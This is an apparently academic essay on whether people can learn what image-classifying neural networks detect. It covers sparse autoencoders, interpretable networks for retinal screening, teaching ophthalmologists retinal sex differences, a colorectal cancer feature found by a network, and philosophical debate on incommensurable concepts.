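This test measures whether the score would change, so it goes further than the one that Glocker and colleagues criticised, in which researchers showed only that a disease network contained information about race. But the direction may still represent something other than stripes, such as grass, if most of the striped pictures also had grass in them.

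In the retinal case, researchers could test for longer vessels or a darker disc only because someone had thought of those properties. If the network relied on a property that nobody had named, every test could come back negative. There is also little evidence that such methods help people find what a network uses. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial images in which researchers had planted the features that biased a network. People identified those features no better with concept-based or counterfactual explanations than with no explanation.

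### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to list properties in advance. They are meant to address the difficulty of interpreting units one at a time. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single feature may be spread over many units. A network may also represent more features than it has units by using a different combination of units for each feature.

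A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network. It takes the numbers in one layer of the image network, x, and converts them into a longer list of feature strengths, f. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The computer adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following as small as possible over many images:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Together, the two terms favour an accurate description with only a few active features for any one image.

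Suppose an image produces the numbers (3, 4) in the layer. The autoencoder could describe them as a feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 3 plus a feature with direction (0, 1) at strength 4, or as a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

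The features come without names, so researchers look at the images or regions that activate a feature most and guess what those have in common. They face the same difficulty with single units. In practice, the autoencoder also doesn't rebuild the numbers exactly, and whatever it misses may still affect the network's answer. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a larger error.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well people can read such features in six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models (large networks trained for general use), including CLIP and DINOv3. The analysis covered 377 participants, who tried to predict where in a new picture a feature would be active or to describe what it represented. The foundation models' features were consistently harder to read than those of label-trained networks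 of the same size. Readability was also unrelated to how well a network performed on any of the study's benchmarks.

The 2026 experiment strengthens Zimmermann and colleagues' earlier finding that better networks are not easier to interpret. Their result might have been an artefact of assuming that single units carry the features, but the 2026 experiment doesn't depend on that assumption. Predicting where one feature is active is still a much smaller task than predicting the network's answer, which depends on many features.

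### Networks built to be read

Engineers can design a network whose evidence people can read directly, instead of trying to explain a finished one. BagNet divides a picture into small overlapping patches, calculates each patch's evidence for a class separately, and combines these numbers into the class's score. A heat map of the numbers shows exactly how much each patch contributed, because the network calculates the score from them.

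People still had trouble using BagNet's heat maps. Kim and colleagues showed participants four maps for a photograph of a bird, one for each of four species, and asked which species the network had chosen. Participants only had to find the map with the most evidence. They succeeded 50% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly and 30% of the time when it had not, compared with 25% for guessing. The maps for the leading species probably looked too similar.

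Other networks compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from the training photographs. This gives the kind of reason a birdwatcher might give, such as "this wing looks like that wing". ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and adds up how strongly each one matches. ProtoTree has 511 prototypes arranged in a tree and classifies a photograph by checking for at most ten of them, one after another.

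But the network's similarity scores may not match people's judgments. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the matches that ProtoTree had made, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. Given only the last two questions for a photograph, people reached the right species 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They understood how a decision tree works, scoring 86.5% on a simple example, but they had difficulty judging whether a prototype was present, so they could follow ProtoTree's sequence of questions without being able to reproduce its answers.

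*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in the experiments had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people rate inconsistently, and could not see the network's match scores. Both problems could have lowered their results. Showing the scores would have helped participants copy the network's answers without teaching them to see the matches.

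### Boxes around signs of disease

Networks of this kind have done better in a medical task where doctors already know what to look for. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and in its early stages it appears as tiny bulges in the vessels and small bleeds. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a version of BagNet to detect it in fundus photographs. Each patch measures 33 by 33 pixels in a picture 512 pixels wide. Training added a sparsity penalty, like that of the autoencoders, to the network's error:

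error on the labels + λ Σ |evidence at each position|

This leaves most of the map near zero, so a few patches account for most of the score. The network was right on 90.6% of the test photographs, slightly below the 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its AUC was also lower, at 0.904 compared with 0.935.

The researchers drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence, and 94% of the boxes contained a sign of disease that ophthalmologists had marked. The figure was 66% for boxes drawn from an after-the-fact heat map of the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 may also have used other parts of the eye, so its heat map could be faithful despite the lower figure.

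Six ophthalmologists then judged whether photographs showed any retinopathy. They worked alone, with the network's answer and confidence, or with up to twelve boxes as well:

| | Alone | With the network's answer | With boxes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Seeing the network's answer accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The boxes seem to have helped with mild disease, but the difference between 62% and 73% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The gain in speed was clearer. Three of the six ophthalmologists co-authored the paper. A third of the photographs in each task showed mild disease, so the tasks were unlike ordinary screening.

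The experiment measured how well ophthalmologists diagnose with help, so it can't show whether they learned to replicate the network. The researchers chose photographs on which the network was right 75% of the time, so an ophthalmologist who copied its answers would also have scored 75%. They also didn't test the ophthalmologists afterwards without the boxes.

With this design, a person could check the network's last step by averaging about 3,600 numbers, one for each of roughly 60 by 60 patches, most of them close to zero. But each number still comes from many layers of filters. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when a disease covers large areas of the retina. If a difference between men's and women's eyes were spread thinly over the whole photograph, a network like this might miss it or produce a map with a little evidence everywhere.

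### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

Most explanations of medical networks are still post hoc, meaning that a separate method explains a network that wasn't designed to be readable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the case against such explanations before answering it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a network would be equal to it, making the network unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Other critics call the resulting understanding "ersatz" and point to an experiment in which saliency methods produced reassuring heat maps for untrained networks. Some experiments have also found that explanations make people rely too much on a machine.

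Rudin's argument is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation, because a description can be incomplete without being false. "The score rises with the length of the vessels" could be true of a network and still leave out almost everything else about it. Her argument works better against methods that imitate a network with a simpler model. If the simpler model agrees with the network on 95% of patients, then for the other 5% it explains an answer that the network did not give.

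Hatherley and colleagues concede that after-the-fact explanations do not replicate a network's reasoning, but defend using them because of their results. They cite an experiment in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points compared with seeing the network's answers alone. The maps made radiologists more likely to accept the network's right answers and overrule its wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. They add that doctors' own explanations often fail to match what led to their judgements, and that patients rely on those explanations anyway. Developers can also reduce over-reliance, for instance by making doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

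They concede too much when they write that any match between such an explanation and the network's reasoning is a matter of chance. Grad-CAM calculates its map from the network's internal numbers, so the map carries information about where the network responded, but not about what was there. Still, the benefits they describe don't require the explanation to be faithful to the network's reasoning. A heat map that happened to fall on lung lesions would help a radiologist find them even if the network had relied on something else.

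A doctor who wants to learn from a network needs a faithful explanation, one that closely matches how the system works, according to Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) in *Critical Engagement*. They imagine a doctor who disagrees with a system's choice of treatment and finds that the choice depended partly on the patient's ethnicity. She then learns that the ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the explanation had been unfaithful, she would have been weighing a reason that played no part in the recommendation. Lim and colleagues therefore count an after-the-fact explanation as transparent only if it is faithful, and they leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most capable systems.

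The two sides have different uses in mind, as the retinal cases show. An ophthalmologist can check whether a box on an image of a diabetic patient's retina contains a bleed without knowing how the computer chose it. But when a network judges a patient's sex and the box is around the optic disc, she has nothing to check until she knows how men's discs differ from women's.

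## Can people learn to see what a network has found?

An ophthalmologist who knows that a network responds to the optic disc still has to learn what to look for there. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex face a similar difficulty, and an experiment on their skill is the usual precedent for teaching people a pattern they cannot find by themselves.

### One minute of instruction

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but outward signs such as the comb don't appear until a month after hatching. Professional sexers therefore open the chick's vent and look at the bead, a swelling the size of a pinhead. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Experts often claim to have no idea how they decide, according to *The art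 of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002).

Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without finding how male chicks differ from females. He and Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference in shape. The bead bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females.

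They tested this on 36 students and staff with no experience of the task. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures. Half the people then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Nobody received feedback. The instructed group improved from 60.5% to 84%, while the others got slightly worse. Five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures, but this doesn't mean the novices had become better at the job, because the pictures overrepresented rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to make its shape clearer.

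The errors are more informative than the averages. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group got each picture right. The correlation between the novices' results and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. Pictures that are hard for everyone would have been hard for the novices before the instructions too, so the rise is good evidence that the novices had begun to use what the professionals used.

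Biederman and Shiffrar expected this cue to be easy to learn because a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle, and people readily notice such features. People are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths and degrees of curvature, which appear to change with the viewing angle. Most of the known differences between men's and women's retinas are matters of degree, so they are probably harder for ophthalmologists to learn to see.

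### Measuring the retina by hand

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2020) tested whether measurements eye doctors already knew could also identify sex, without trying to find out what a network was doing. The researchers photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, young Japanese volunteers who were mostly short-sighted. On average, the area around the optic disc was redder in the men and greener and bluer in the women. The women's discs were also more oval, and their upper artery on the temple side ran closer to the fovea.

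They combined the measurements in the statistical formula that Korot and colleagues later cited, and tested it on each eye after fitting it to the other 111. The result was an AUC of 77.9%, though their abstract calls it an accuracy rate. It would be less impressive as an accuracy, because someone who answered "man" every time would be right for 68% of these volunteers but would have an AUC of only 50%.

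The formula gives different scores to the average man's and the average woman's measurements, and more than three-quarters of that difference comes from the colour around the disc. The rest comes from the arteries and the shape of the disc. No single measurement separated the sexes well, and Yamashita and colleagues suggest that this is why people do not notice the difference by looking. An expert needed about ten minutes to measure one photograph.

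The formula has since worked on a larger group. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements of 1,653 healthy eyes from residents aged 40 or over of the Japanese island of Kumejima. The AUC was 80.4%. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network by Munk and colleagues that reached about the same AUC, 80%, from fundus photographs. In children, the measurements were of little use at the age of eight and a half (56.3%) but much better at eleven and a half (73.1%). The increase around puberty suggests that the measurements reflect a real bodily difference rather than how the photographs were taken.

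A person who patiently measures a retinal photograph with a ruler and software can therefore identify sex much better than by guessing, at least when the photograph is clear. The researchers had to exclude 555 of the 2,208 normal eyes from Kumejima because they could not make all the measurements. They chose the measurements from clinical knowledge, so a network with the same AUC could be using entirely different features.

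### A quiz about veins

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to the first Japanese study in a letter with the same title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They started from a network instead, which they trained on photographs from UK Biobank and which identified sex with 82.9% accuracy. Covering the area around the optic disc with a grey square strongly affected the network's score in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half.

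Several guesses about the cause failed. The researchers drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but neither the boxes' sizes nor the distance between them separated the sexes. They also wondered whether the network detected a patchiness in women's retinas, which could arise because each of a woman's cells normally uses only one of her two X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and should lack this patchiness, yet the network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female.

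They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, and noticed the blood vessels near the disc. The angles between the vessels did correlate with sex. They chose to teach the angle between the upper and lower veins on the nose side of the disc because it was the easiest to judge by eye.

Their online quiz had a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback, and 50 test photographs without it. The letter reports 210 participants, although its counts of 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others add up to 220. The average score was 54%, and pooling people's answers raised it only to 58%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

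The best participants scored around 70%, but this is weak evidence of individual talent. If all 210 people had a true accuracy of 54%, about three would still get 35 or more of the 50 photographs right by luck. Dieck and colleagues report that people who took the test several times did particularly well, which could reflect practice or extra chances to be lucky.

Part of the difficulty was applying the rule. Participants were consistently right about some photographs in which the angle was plainly wide or narrow, but they had trouble with a photograph of a man's eye in which a vein near the middle could count as either the upper or the lower vein. The researchers' processing had also evened out the photographs' colours, so neither the people nor the network had much access to the colour differences that matter most in the Japanese formula.

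### From fourteen hypotheses to five

The ophthalmologists who scored 51.62% at the start were part of a longer project in which Delavari and colleagues wanted to turn a network's unexplained success into facts that a doctor could learn. They used interpretability methods to come up with guesses to test on eyes that the network had never processed.

The researchers made heat maps with a version of Grad-CAM and had a computer alter fundus photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. In the "male" versions, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared, and the optic disc had a sharper edge. From these pictures the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses, including that men's vessels have a greater total length and that men's discs are larger and brighter.

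They measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes as predicted. They then measured those nine in another 400, correcting for testing many hypotheses at once, and five of the differences replicated. The table gives the averages in the 400 photographs and the size of each difference in standard deviations for both sets.

| Measurement | Men | Women | Difference, first 100 | Difference, next 400 |
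|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions and endpoints of vessels | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length (pixels) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Vessel cover, upper temple-side quarter | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the larger set. This is common when researchers select results from a small sample, because chance often inflates the ones that pass. Without the second test, the researchers would have taught doctors four false rules and exaggerated the other five.

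The differences that remained are small. Someone who counted vessel junctions perfectly and always chose the eye with more of them would pick the man's eye from a pair about 58% of the time. The five measurements are not independent, because three of them describe the same network of vessels in slightly different ways. If those three are counted as one, an ideal observer who combined the measurements would reach about 62%, compared with 65% if all five were independent.

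### Fifteen minutes with the ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people who had no experience with fundus photographs. Everyone watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. The lesson took about 15 minutes. The tests before and after the lesson each had 100 pairs and no feedback.

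| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.62% | 74.31% | 65.89% |
| Novices | 51.97% | 80.23% | 66.16% |

Both groups improved by about 14 percentage points, so the ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage in learning the task. As in the chick experiment, the hard part may be discovering the rule, after which almost anyone can apply it. Scores on a separate test of how well people learn to recognise unfamiliar objects did not predict how much they improved.

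The scores were also less spread out after the lesson. The standard deviation fell from 6.5 points among the ophthalmologists and 8.0 among the novices to about 4 in both groups. If everyone had guessed on 100 pairs, it would have been about 5. The spread before the lesson may have been wider than that because some people noticed a real difference, such as darkness around the disc, but did not know which sex it went with. Those who guessed the direction correctly would have scored higher, and the others lower.

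Scores dropped between practice and the final test, from 80% to 66% for the novices. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have needed feedback to keep applying what they had learned. No group received only the presentation or only the practice, so it is unclear which part of the lesson helped.

Whether 66% is a good score depends on which network it is compared with. The researchers' own network had AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728. After a quarter of an hour, people did about as well as the lower result and worse than the higher one. Korot's and Poplin's networks did much better, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97. The researchers trained their network on only 3,306 photographs, compared with 1.8 million for Poplin's.

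People did better in the Vancouver study than in Dieck's quiz, even allowing for the different formats. Choosing between two eyes is easier than judging one alone, so an unbiased viewer who scores 66% on pairs should get about 61% on single photographs. That is still well above the 54% that Dieck's participants scored. The Vancouver lesson covered several features instead of one angle, which may explain some of the difference, but the photographs and the people also differed.

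### Cancer cells beside fat

Pathologists have learned a feature from a network with more success. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients, labelled only with how long each patient survived. It predicted five-year survival with AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.69 in two other groups of patients. The facts doctors normally use, such as how far the cancer had spread and how abnormal its cells looked, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

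To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of these 200 kinds of patch in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the scores. Three pathologists examined examples from ten of the most informative groups and described what each group showed. The group most strongly associated with high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called it the tumour adipose feature.

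People could recognise the feature, sorting patches with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. A computer's measurement of this feature alone predicted survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, almost as well as the whole network, though the two may disagree on individual patients.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could use the feature in ordinary work. Two pathologists studied example patches and some practice cases. They then separately scored slides from 258 people treated at an Italian hospital, using normal microscopes and without knowing what had happened to the patients. Patients in whom the feature was widespread had an 87% higher risk of dying at any given time than patients in whom it was absent, after adjustment for cancer stage. Small amounts of the feature made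 no detectable difference to the risk.

In 90% of cases, the two pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread (a kappa of 0.69). L'Imperio and colleagues note that this is at least as good as the agreement for some signs that pathologists have used for years. The study had only two readers, both specialists in the digestive system, so it is too early to say how well others would do.

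This feature suits human vision much better than the retinal differences do. Like the chick's bead, it is in one place and has visible edges, and a pathologist can tell whether tumour cells lie beside fat without estimating a length or an average.

Pathologists in Augsburg had found nearly the same thing without a network. They had described areas where tumour cells directly touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them, and had linked these areas to poor survival. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) examined 175 published patches of the network's feature. They saw direct contact in 66.9% of them, including all of the 25 most typical, and in none of 125 comparison patches.

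Tumour cells near fat may be a less informative sign than tumour cells in direct contact with it. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, about a third had tumour cells near fat, and Reitsam and colleagues found no significant link between this and survival. The sample was too small to rule one out, but a pathologist who learns "tumour cells near fat" from the patches may have learned a slightly looser version of the sign that matters. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) adds evidence from more than 4,000 patients that direct contact is more common in tumours to which networks give a high risk score. Several familiar warning signs were also more common in those tumours.

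### Teaching with examples instead of rules

All these lessons depended on someone putting the feature into words. Another approach is to use a network to choose or alter the examples, and have learners work out the pattern themselves. In *L-WISE* (2025), Talbot and colleagues used a robust network to estimate how hard each training picture would be for people, and to alter pictures to make their correct category more obvious. Learners began with easier, exaggerated pictures and moved on to harder ones. On new, unaltered pictures of moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, their accuracy gains were 33% to 72% relative to people who had practised in the ordinary way.

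Experts already knew these categories, so the experiment did not test whether people can learn something that only a network had found. But the same method might help with retinas. A learner could compare a more male and a more female version of the same retinal picture, which would differ mainly in what the network responds to.

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used pairs of that kind to discover features of faces. They trained a network to predict from a police photograph whether a judge would jail the person before trial, then generated faces that changed gradually from low to high predicted risk of jail. People who compared the ends of the range said the faces differed in how well-groomed they looked and how full they were. Other people rated real photographs for these two qualities, and the ratings helped predict the judges' decisions. The viewers could name these features because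 the generated pairs made them conspicuous. However, the two features left much of the network's prediction unexplained.

In experiments on spotting computer-generated faces, by contrast, participants usually learn cues that people, rather than networks, found. In a 2025 experiment by Katie Gray and colleagues, people with typical face recognition identified 31% of fake faces without instruction and 51% with about five minutes of instruction on common flaws, such as odd hairlines or teeth. For people with exceptional face recognition, the share rose from 41% to 64%. Brief lessons can help with subtle images, but these results don't show whether people can learn from the evidence a network uses.

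One such test used AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal numbers for directions associated with particular plans, much as concept-based methods search an image network for stripes. They discarded any direction that a second network could not learn from examples, and any that was already common in records of human games. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles they tried afterward.

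The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters had to grasp them from the moves alone. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters also could not have been following AlphaZero's procedure, since it examines thousands of positions before each move. At most, they had learned to recognise some situations in which it would choose a surprising plan.

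### The network's evidence or another cue?

People can replicate a network's output with any cue that works, but to replicate its evidence they must use the same cue as the network. Delavari and colleagues write that their results fit the idea that people adopted all the knowledge gained from the network. They base this on similar scores, but two observers can get similar scores using different cues.

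The researchers confirmed that the five features differ between men and women, but not that the network relies on them. They drew their hypotheses from the heat maps and altered photographs, then compared the measurements with the patients' sex rather than with the network's scores. A simple check would be whether, among men's eyes alone, the network gives higher "male" scores to those with longer vessels, and likewise among women's. A stronger check would be to lengthen the vessels or darken the area around the disc in a photograph and see whether the network's answers and the trained viewers' answers change together.

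The learners may also have used more than the five features. They scored 66%, slightly more than the 62% to 65% that perfect use of the measurements would give. The test photographs may have differed more than the 400 in which the researchers measured the features. Or the learners may have picked up another cue during the 50 practice pairs, such as the general colour of the retina, which anyone can see and which was the most useful property in the Japanese formula.

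Individual images provide a little evidence. Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's confidence and the network's confidence in correctly classifying the same photographs. If both had relied mainly on the angle of the veins, photographs with a very wide or very narrow angle should have been easy for both. The network probably used much more than that angle, and people's scores were so close to chance that a modest correlation would have been hard to detect.

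The link between the cancer feature and the network's scores is better established, because Wulczyn and colleagues measured it directly. It is still only a correlation, since they did not remove the fat from a slide to see whether the predicted risk fell.

### What separates trained people from the best networks

Expressing the retinal results as d′, which measures the strength of the evidence, puts them on one scale. The comparison is rough because the photographs and patients differed between studies.

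| | AUC or forced-choice score | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Formula with 42 hand measurements | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Korot's network | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| Poplin's network | 0.97 | 2.66 |

The step from 0.58 to 1.21 involves features that people already know how to measure. A viewer has to estimate a retina's angles, lengths and average colours by eye and combine them with sensible weights, and Biederman and Shiffrar's remarks about length and curvature suggest that she will do this badly. Software that showed the measurements beside the photograph would remove most of this difficulty, but she would then be reading numbers more than looking at the photograph.

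Better eyesight or judgement would not take her from 1.21 to 2.66 if she used only the known measurements. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that these measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes. Some of the missing features may be easy to describe once someone looks for them. For instance, the Vancouver researchers tested no hypothesis about the structure of the macula beyond its vessels, although other studies had pointed to that region. Part of the best networks' lead could also come from confounders in the photographs, which an ophthalmologist would have no reason to learn.

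Dieck and colleagues go further and suggest that the remaining features may be "unknown or even unconceivable to us". But their participants had practised on only 50 photographs, and the people in Vancouver on 50 pairs. The chick sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and several years of sexing about a million birds a year to master the rarest types. At ten seconds per labelled photograph, an ophthalmologist could study 10,000 retinas in 28 hours. An experiment of that length would be a much better test of what people can learn to see.

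## Could some network features lie beyond human concepts?

An ophthalmologist who studied 10,000 labelled retinas and still fell short of the best networks might only need better teaching. Or she might be unable to form any idea of what the networks respond to, as Dieck and colleagues suspected. The argument for this more drastic possibility has three premises:

1. Some networks succeed by relying on features that generalise, which means that the features still go with the right answer on new data.
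2. Nobody now has a concept for some of these features.
3. Nobody could acquire one.

If all three are true, people cannot replicate some of what networks do. But this argument is about evidence replication by someone who recognises the evidence. It does not rule out procedure replication with aids, because the clerk with her list of weights can calculate a feature without knowing what it is.

### Stand-ins for concepts

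*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) defines a concept as a mental representation that is fairly stable, can be revised and combined with others, and helps to explain what its owner can do. This is a modest standard, and some animals meet it. The parrot Alex, whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied, could answer questions about whether objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. To do this, he had to separate an object's colour from its shape and compare each on its own.

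Boge doubts that networks meet even this standard. He proposes that they instead develop functional concept proxies, meaning anything in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one range of tasks but not in some task outside that range. His example is a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units in it that were active where the picture showed trees, and setting those units to zero made the trees disappear. In that task, the units worked as a concept of a tree would. But other units produced meaningless grey-violet smudges. A person would never learn that smudges belong in a bedroom, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels go together and not what a bed is.

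His evidence that such proxies explain networks' success comes mainly from physics. When a particle decays, physicists can work out its mass from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to pick out simulated collisions containing a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that every value of this reconstructed mass was equally common, with or without the new particle, which made the mass useless as a clue. In one version of the simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In the other, the researchers also had to remove a clue about the angles at which electrons and their antiparticles fly off before the network did no better than chance. The network had therefore relied on the same quantities physicists use, although nobody had told it to calculate them.

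Another network, SciNet, predicted a pendulum's future position from its past positions, and had to compress the information into three internal numbers. One matched the strength of the pendulum's damping, another matched the constant that sets how strongly it springs back, and the third was hardly active. Boge observes that the researchers could interpret these numbers easily only because they already knew which quantities to plot them against.

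In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reacting to slight cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that rely on cues that fail elsewhere, such as the style of one hospital's X-rays. In the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, a network relies on features that do hold up on new data, but people cannot recognise them, so they can't say why the network is right or build a theory from its success. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote in 2020 that the program AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein shapes without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how the shapes arise.

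The physics experiments are good evidence that networks find useful features by themselves, but weaker evidence that people lack concepts for some of those features, because mass and damping were already familiar. For the second claim, Boge relies on adversarial images and on Buckner's suggestion that some predictive features are inscrutable to people. The claim is plausible, but it is easy to confuse a missing concept with a missing fact. Nobody knew that men's retinal vessels are slightly longer in total than women's, though every ophthalmologist had the concepts of a vessel and of length. Researchers have explained part of the retinal networks' success so far, and that explanation needed no new concepts.

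Boge leaves open the possibility that people could acquire the concepts. He calls the problem "contingent", and his examples from the history of physics show people acquiring concepts that nobody had before, such as spin and entanglement. A formula that works for unknown reasons can be a step towards a new concept. Johannes Rydberg had a formula that fitted the spacing of the lines in a spectrum without any of the concepts that Niels Bohr later used in his model of the atom, and Bohr said that the formula had greatly influenced him.

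Boge is more pessimistic about cases that would require many complex new concepts at once. Suppose that each of GoogLeNet's 7,000 or so units needed a new concept, and that learning each concept meant studying 10,000 photographs, which would take 28 hours. Learning them all would take one person 196,000 hours, or 98 years of full-time work. A person could learn any one of the concepts, and a group could divide the work, but nobody could learn them all.

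### Abstractions with no common measure

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) makes the stronger claim that the abstractions of deep learning are incommensurable with human ones. Her example is a network that recognises handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval, while the network detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels. According to Fazi, people did not arrive at the network's representations themselves and could not have done so.

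The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories. They argued that a new theory changes the meanings of words, so some terms of the old theory have no equivalent in the new one. Fazi takes from them the idea that an explanation can fail because the two sides have no common terms. She goes further than they did, because two groups of scientists are at least all human, while a person and a machine share no experience or way of life. She therefore warns that researchers who try to translate a network's workings into human terms may find that there is nothing to translate.

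Her premise about experience is true, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. People share no experience with a thermometer either, yet they know exactly what its reading depends on. Thermometers are simpler than networks and people designed them, but that means networks are hard to understand because they are complex and have no designer, not because people share no experience with them. Networks also learn some familiar features. The first layers of networks trained on photographs usually contain edge detectors, which engineers had already designed by hand. The pathologists in Augsburg had described tumour cells touching fat without help from the network that found nearly the same sign.

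Pavone and Plebe (2021), in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, adopt Fazi's thesis, though they call the word "incommensurable" problematic. They point to differences in materials and parts between brains and computers. Nerve cells carry signals with ions because living tissue cannot use metal wires, and mammals have hundreds of types of nerve cell. These differences make it unlikely that a person looking at a photograph follows the network's procedure, but they have little bearing on whether she could learn to recognise what the network responds to.

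### Could anyone identify a wholly alien concept?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that talk of completely incommensurable ways of thinking makes no sense. He assumes that people have different conceptual schemes only if translation between their languages fails. Suppose someone claims that a creature speaks a language that nobody could translate at all. To treat its noises as speech, we have to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to it. For instance, to assert that perseverance keeps honour bright, the creature must present itself as believing that. Davidson thinks we could hardly attribute such a specific belief to it unless we could translate its words, so evidence that it is speaking would also be evidence that we can translate it.

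Davidson considers whether an interpreter could help. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. We would still need a reason to think that the Saturnian was translating, and if we had only his word, we would begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian. Davidson also remarks that Kuhn brilliantly explains supposedly incommensurable old theories in modern language. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he concludes that we can't make good sense of the idea that different people or cultures conceptualise the world in different ways.

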